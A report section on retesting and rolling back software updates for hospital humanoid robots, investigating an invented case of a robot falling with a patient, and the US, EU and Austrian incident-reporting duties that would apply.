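Even after authorisation, the hospital should ask to see the list of planned changes and the test for each. The FDA would have accepted the manufacturer's tests, which are unlikely to have included this ward's cabinets or its night staff.

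### What to retest, record and be able to reverse

The hospital can start testing an update without moving the robot. If it has saved the model's inputs for every grasp of a medicine box, engineers can run the new version on them and examine the grasps where its choice differs from the old version's. At 60 grasps a day, six months of records give about 10,800 grasps to compare. This checks only the first movement the new version proposes, because a different movement would have changed what the cameras saw next, so physical tests have to follow.

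Those tests need to be large enough to detect a decline. If grasping success falls from 95% to 90%, the robot fails twice as often. The hospital would need about 430 grasps with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, and would probably miss it with only 50.

| What changed | What to retest | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Saved inputs, grasps, and stops at many points in each task | Empty ward |
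| Runtime monitor or balance software | Every speed limit and stop, under full load | Bench |
| Hand, finger or camera | Grasps and scans with the ward's own boxes | Bench |
| Speech recognition | Medicine and cabinet names, spoken by night staff with background noise | Empty ward |
| Building map | One trip to every cabinet and parking place | Supervised use |
| Urgent security fix | Logins, stops and loss of the network, on the same day | Supervised use |

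Testing after an update need not take as long as the first time. If the model changes but the scanner does not, the 300 tests with wrong boxes still count. The hospital should update one robot before the others and keep it on task A for the first few nights. Updates should not install automatically while a robot is working, since a reboot halfway through a delivery could leave the robot in a corridor holding a box of medicines.

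For each update, the hospital should record the old and new versions, the changes the manufacturer reported, the test results, who accepted the update and when each robot received it. It should also record which claims in the safety case the update affects, and should not use the update on the ward until someone can determine this.

Before accepting a new version, the hospital should make sure it can restore the old one, along with the matching map and monitor settings. Staff should rehearse this, because an older model may not work with a newer map. Restoring the old version can also reopen a security hole that the update had closed. If it does, the robot should stay parked until the manufacturer supplies a better fix. If part of the model runs in the manufacturer's data centre, the hospital can't restore the old version itself, so the contract should require the manufacturer to keep that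 version running for an agreed period, perhaps 90 days, and to switch back to it within an hour of a call from the ward.

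## Investigating and reporting an incident

A robot can injure someone on the ward even after an update that passed every test. Finding the cause depends largely on what happens in the first hour, because restarting the robot, mopping the floor or an automatic software download can destroy the evidence.

### The first hour

The patient comes first, but the order of the later steps also matters:

1. Staff call for help and examine the patient before moving her. If the 60 kg robot is lying on her, at least two people lift it off.
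2. Someone cuts the power to the motors but leaves the computer running. A robot that is still standing has to sit down first. One on the floor can't fall any further, but some humanoids try to get up again by themselves.
3. The engineer on call blocks updates and remote commands, lets the event log finish copying to the hospital's server, and then disconnects the robot from the network.
4. The engineer saves the video, joint data and sensor readings, and asks the manufacturer and the operator's employer in writing to stop deleting theirs.
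5. The engineer writes down the versions of the model, monitor, balance software and map, and the serial numbers of the hands and sensors.
6. Somebody photographs the room, the floor and the patient's footwear before anyone cleans up.
7. A doctor tells the patient or her family what happened.
8. The manager on duty decides whether the other robots stop.

Shutting down the robot's computer can erase the data in its working memory. A restart may also reset a faulty sensor to zero, so the fault is gone by the time anyone tests it. But if the battery is smoking or swollen, staff should get everyone out and treat it as a fire, even if that means losing the data.

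The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples of changes that can spoil an investigation, including software updates, replaced hardware, altered settings, edited logs and disabled monitoring tools. The current text of the AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities before making any such change while investigating. The hospital can apply the same rule to its own engineers, whatever the robot's legal class. Austria goes further for medical devices. According to *Medical devices vigilance*, a page from the national regulator BASG, nobody may destroy a device involved in an incident, and the hospital must protect the patient's legal position. If the hospital sends the robot back for repair the next morning, it loses control of its main piece of evidence.

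The doctor should tell the patient that a robot was involved, apologise, and explain what the hospital doesn't know yet. Guessing at a cause is risky because the first guess is often wrong and hard to take back. The nurse should write her own account before she sees the video, since watching it can change what she remembers. A colleague should take over her patients.

A simple rule for the other robots is to park any that share a part or program still under suspicion. After a fall, that means every robot with the same balance software, including those that carry only linen, which staff can carry themselves for a few days.

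### A fall during task C

In this invented case, an 81-year-old woman wants to go to the toilet at about 3:15 a.m. local time. The robot steadies her as she rises from a low chair, then loses its balance and falls with her. She breaks her hip. The hospital installed a new version of the model, 3.3.0, two days earlier.

The investigators build this timeline from several systems:

| Time (UTC) | Source | Event |
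|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05.0 | Event log | Nurse 31 authorises task C; model 3.3.0, monitor 1.8; software in control |
| 02:14:31.4 | Event log | Nurse confirms that she is beside the patient with her hands free |
| 02:14:48.9 | Call-bell system | Emergency bell rings in room 9 |
| 02:14:50.6 | Robot's video | Nurse leaves the picture |
| 02:14:52.2 | Hand sensor | Patient starts to lean on the robot's hand |
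| 02:14:54.0 | Joint data, hand sensor | Hand is 0.60 m in front of the toes and carries 13 kg |
| 02:14:54.1 | Joint data | Robot starts to tip forward |
| 02:14:55.3 | Motion sensor | Robot and patient hit the floor |
| 02:14:57.8 | Operator's console | Operator 2 answers the alarm |

The call-bell system's clock was 1.8 seconds fast, so the recorded time of the bell had to be corrected. Without the correction, the bell would have appeared to ring a tenth of a second after the nurse walked away, and she would have seemed to leave for no reason.

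Each of the six plausible causes needs a different record to confirm it or rule it out. Esposito and colleagues similarly argue that in robotic surgery, records made at the time may be particularly important for telling a technical fault from a human or organisational one.

| Possible cause | What the investigators find | Missing record that would leave it undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | It was dry, and the feet did not slide before the robot tipped | Joint data, or a friction test before cleaning |
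| Hand sensor | The load calculated from the arm's motor currents is also about 13 kg | Motor currents |
| Model | In 20 reruns on the saved inputs, it always stretches the arm to about 0.60 m | The exact inputs |
| Update | On the same inputs, the old version stops at about 0.45 m | A working copy of the old version |
| Remote operator | The console sent no command before the fall | The console's own log |
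| Staffing | One nurse had 24 patients, and an emergency called her away | The staff rota and call-bell log |

The robot fell because its arm reached too far. A 13 kg load at 0.60 m produces a forward turning force of about 77 newton-metres (13 × 9.81 × 0.60), but the robot's weight can counter only about 71. At the old version's reach of 0.45 m, the same load would have produced about 57, and the robot would probably have stayed upright.

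The monitor worked as designed and did not step in, because it allowed up to 14 kg on the hand. Engineers had chosen that limit for an arm reaching half a metre, and nobody changed it when the new model began to reach further.

This calculation treats the robot as a rigid object, but a real robot can lean back or take a step. The investigators should therefore repeat the movement on a second robot with a weighted dummy, once with each version of the model.

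The Commission's draft treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The update meets that test. Staffing is harder to judge because no record can show whether the nurse would have held the patient if she had stayed. She would have had 1.2 seconds to do it while a 60 kg robot fell in the same direction.

Investigators will learn more by asking why the robot carried on without the nurse than by blaming her for leaving. The monitor should limit turning force instead of weight, and the robot should lower the patient back into the chair if the staff member walks away. The hospital should also include low chairs in its tests after updates and assign a second staff member to this task.

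### Who must be told, and by when

In the US, the robot in task C is a medical device, so the hospital must follow the rules in the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. It must report the broken hip to the manufacturer within 10 work days, and would also have to tell the FDA directly if the patient died. The hospital must report even without proof that the robot contributed. For deaths, the wording reproduced by FindLaw, a legal website, requires a report once information from any source "reasonably suggests" that the device may have contributed.

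The manufacturer then normally has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA. If the hospital and the manufacturer both use all their time, the FDA may not hear about the broken hip for about 44 days. The hospital can voluntarily report it to the FDA much sooner. It can also report a malfunction that hurt nobody, though it has no duty to.

If the nurse was hurt too, the hospital may have to tell the workplace safety agency, OSHA. The eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* covers employees only. The hospital must report the injury if the nurse is admitted for treatment within 24 hours of the accident, but not if she goes home with her wrist in a cast.

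In the EU, the manufacturer again has the main duty to report. The Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2017), gives it 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 to report a death or an "unanticipated" serious deterioration in someone's health. For a fall that seriously harms someone, it would be safer to assume 10 days, although the manufacturer might argue that its risk analysis had anticipated falls. If it is unsure whether an incident is reportable, it must still report it.

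The regulation only requires EU countries to "encourage and enable" reports from health professionals and patients, so the hospital's own duty depends on national law. Austrian hospitals must report serious incidents to the regulator immediately, normally through the medical director, and inform the manufacturer. Norway, which also applies EU device law, requires health facilities to report too, according to DMP's *How to report a serious incident*. These rules may change. According to RAPS, the Commission considered incident reporting, among other subjects, when it proposed revising device law.

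The AI Act adds little to the reporting duties for this injury. For medical devices, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A broken hip doesn't qualify, but the provider might have to report a robot whose speech software systematically ignored patients with a foreign accent. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices don't apply until 2 August 2028.

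From then on, a hospital using a high-risk medical robot will also have to inform the provider immediately of a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission's draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the hospital. The exemption for physical injuries appears in the article on providers' duties but not in the one on hospitals' duties. Read literally, the AI Act would therefore require the hospital, but not the manufacturer, to report the broken hip to the authorities.

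| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US device rules, death | Hospital to FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| US device rules, serious injury | Hospital to manufacturer, or to FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| US device rules, manufacturer | Manufacturer to FDA | 30 calendar days; 5 work days if it must act to prevent substantial harm to public health |
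| US workplace rules, death | Employer to OSHA | 8 hours |
| US workplace rules, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Employer to OSHA | 24 hours |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer to national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider to national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

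### If the same robot is legally a machine

Suppose the robot had been carrying linen when the same patient grabbed its arm, and both fell. She would still have broken her hip, but most of these duties would not apply. The FDA's device rules and the EU's device reporting rules would not cover the incident, and neither would Article 73, because the July 2026 amendment removed machinery from its scope. The Commission's draft still lists machinery as covered, so a hospital that relied on the draft would expect a report that no one is required to make.

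Machinery law will get its own version of Article 73 by August 2028, but only for high-risk machines. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to correct any machine they have reason to think breaks the rules. If the machine is dangerous, they must also inform the authorities immediately. This duty is weaker than one to report injuries, because a manufacturer that blames the patient or the nurse for an injury may conclude that it has nothing to report.

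The workplace rules apply whatever the robot's class. In the US, if the linen robot injures a nurse badly enough that she is admitted to hospital, her employer must tell OSHA within 24 hours, but federal law on robots and workplaces requires no report if the robot kills a patient. Some states fill part of this gap. Minnesota, for example, requires hospitals to report falls that seriously injure patients, whatever caused them.

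The hospital can close much of the gap itself through its contract with the manufacturer. It could agree to tell the manufacturer about any injury within 24 hours, and the manufacturer could agree to warn its other customers within three days.

### Evidence of past harm

The largest body of evidence comes from surgical robots, which a surgeon controls throughout. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) summarises US reports on the da Vinci robot from 2000 to 2013. For about 1.75 million operations, the FDA's public database, MAUDE, received 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. That is roughly 88 reported deaths or injuries per 100,000 operations, though a report does not prove that the robot was the cause. In one lawsuit the paper lists, a robot arm allegedly moved by itself during gallbladder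 surgery and cut the patient's liver. The parties settled for $700,000.

Hardware failure is also common in reports about other surgical robots. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 US reports from 2017 to 2021, in which hardware failure during the operation made up 55.7% of events.

*Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) examined 140 reports on robots and navigation systems for joint replacement, filed between July 2012 and December 2025. Companies submitted 137 of them and health services only three. Reporting became mandatory for Australian health facilities in March 2026, so later data should show how much the companies' reports had missed. Eight reports on one navigation system described a wrong result displayed without an error message. Staff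 can easily overlook a fault like that, in which case it goes unreported.

Surveys suggest many known incidents also go unreported. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45% of health professionals had encountered harm or problems involving a medical device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from different but overlapping groups of studies, whose results varied widely, so the gap is only a rough estimate of underreporting.

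Even complete reports would not give a rate of harm without a count of how often people used the device. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, which used the MAUDE database to study a different technology, notes that MAUDE has no such count, that publicity can prompt extra reports, and that some reports may be duplicates. A rise in reports can therefore come from more accidents, more robots in use or more publicity.

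Much less public information is available on delivery robots. In April 2022, the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in Aethon's TUG hospital delivery robot that could have let an intruder steer it or look through its cameras. Aethon released fixes. The disclosure concerned a hazard, not an injury, and provides little evidence of how often such robots hit people.

No public register seems to be dedicated to hospital robots that are not medical devices, although several contain some relevant records. OSHA publishes employers' reports of severe injuries, but these leave out patients. The EU's Safety Gate lists dangerous products that authorities or companies have acted against, rather than accidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor include robots but depend heavily on news coverage, so if a robot delivering linen breaks a patient's hip, the accident may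 never appear in either. A hospital that finds no incidents in these sources should not take that as evidence that a robot is safe.

### Who should investigate?

After an aircraft accident, a state agency investigates under international rules whose sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The manufacturer takes part but doesn't control the findings, and the agency normally publishes its report. With medical devices, the manufacturer usually leads the technical investigation and sends its conclusions to the regulator.

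A manufacturer is well placed to investigate because it has the training data, the test equipment and the engineers who built the robot, and it may have seen the same fault at another hospital. It can also correct every robot within days, whereas an aviation-style investigation often takes a year or more. In the invented case, the manufacturer could withdraw version 3.3.0 the next morning.

But the manufacturer also has a strong financial interest in the answer, since it may have to pay for the injury. It could easily emphasise the nurse's departure and treat the arm's reach as a detail. Manufacturers do not examine the device after every report. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that they had evaluated the device in only 37% of the 5.1 million US reports filed from 2015 to 2019. Some of the other devices may no longer have been available, but the figure is still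 low for a system that relies on manufacturers to find the cause.

An independent agency can examine the manufacturer, the hospital and the regulator together, which matters here because a learned model, an outdated limit and a short-staffed night shift all contributed. Staff may also speak more openly to investigators who cannot discipline them. England created an independent body for health service investigations in 2023, which shows that the approach can work outside aviation. The main weakness of this approach for robots is limited capacity. Few investigators understand learned robot software, they would still need the manufacturer's tools, and no agency could examine every minor incident, such as a dropped box.

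For most incidents, the manufacturer should investigate and give the hospital the data behind its conclusions. For a death, a serious injury or a repeated fault with no clear cause, an independent investigator should lead, with the manufacturer's engineers assisting. The hospital should not lead alone either, because its own staffing may have contributed to the incident. If no agency will investigate, the hospital can hire an outside engineer, who should be present when anyone opens the robot or reruns the model.

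The findings then have to reach other hospitals. Manufacturers of medical devices often use field safety notices to inform users of a risk and recommend what to do, as *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* explains. A manufacturer of a linen robot can send the same kind of notice, and the contract should require it. The manufacturer should send the first notice as soon as there is a credible danger, even if the cause is still uncertain.

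An incident report should give the robot's model, software version and task, the sequence of events, and any possible causes not yet ruled out. A standard category is not enough. Rowe and Rowe found 11 reports of the same software fault, a missing warning about a risky bone cut, spread over four categories, so a search of the largest would have found only five.
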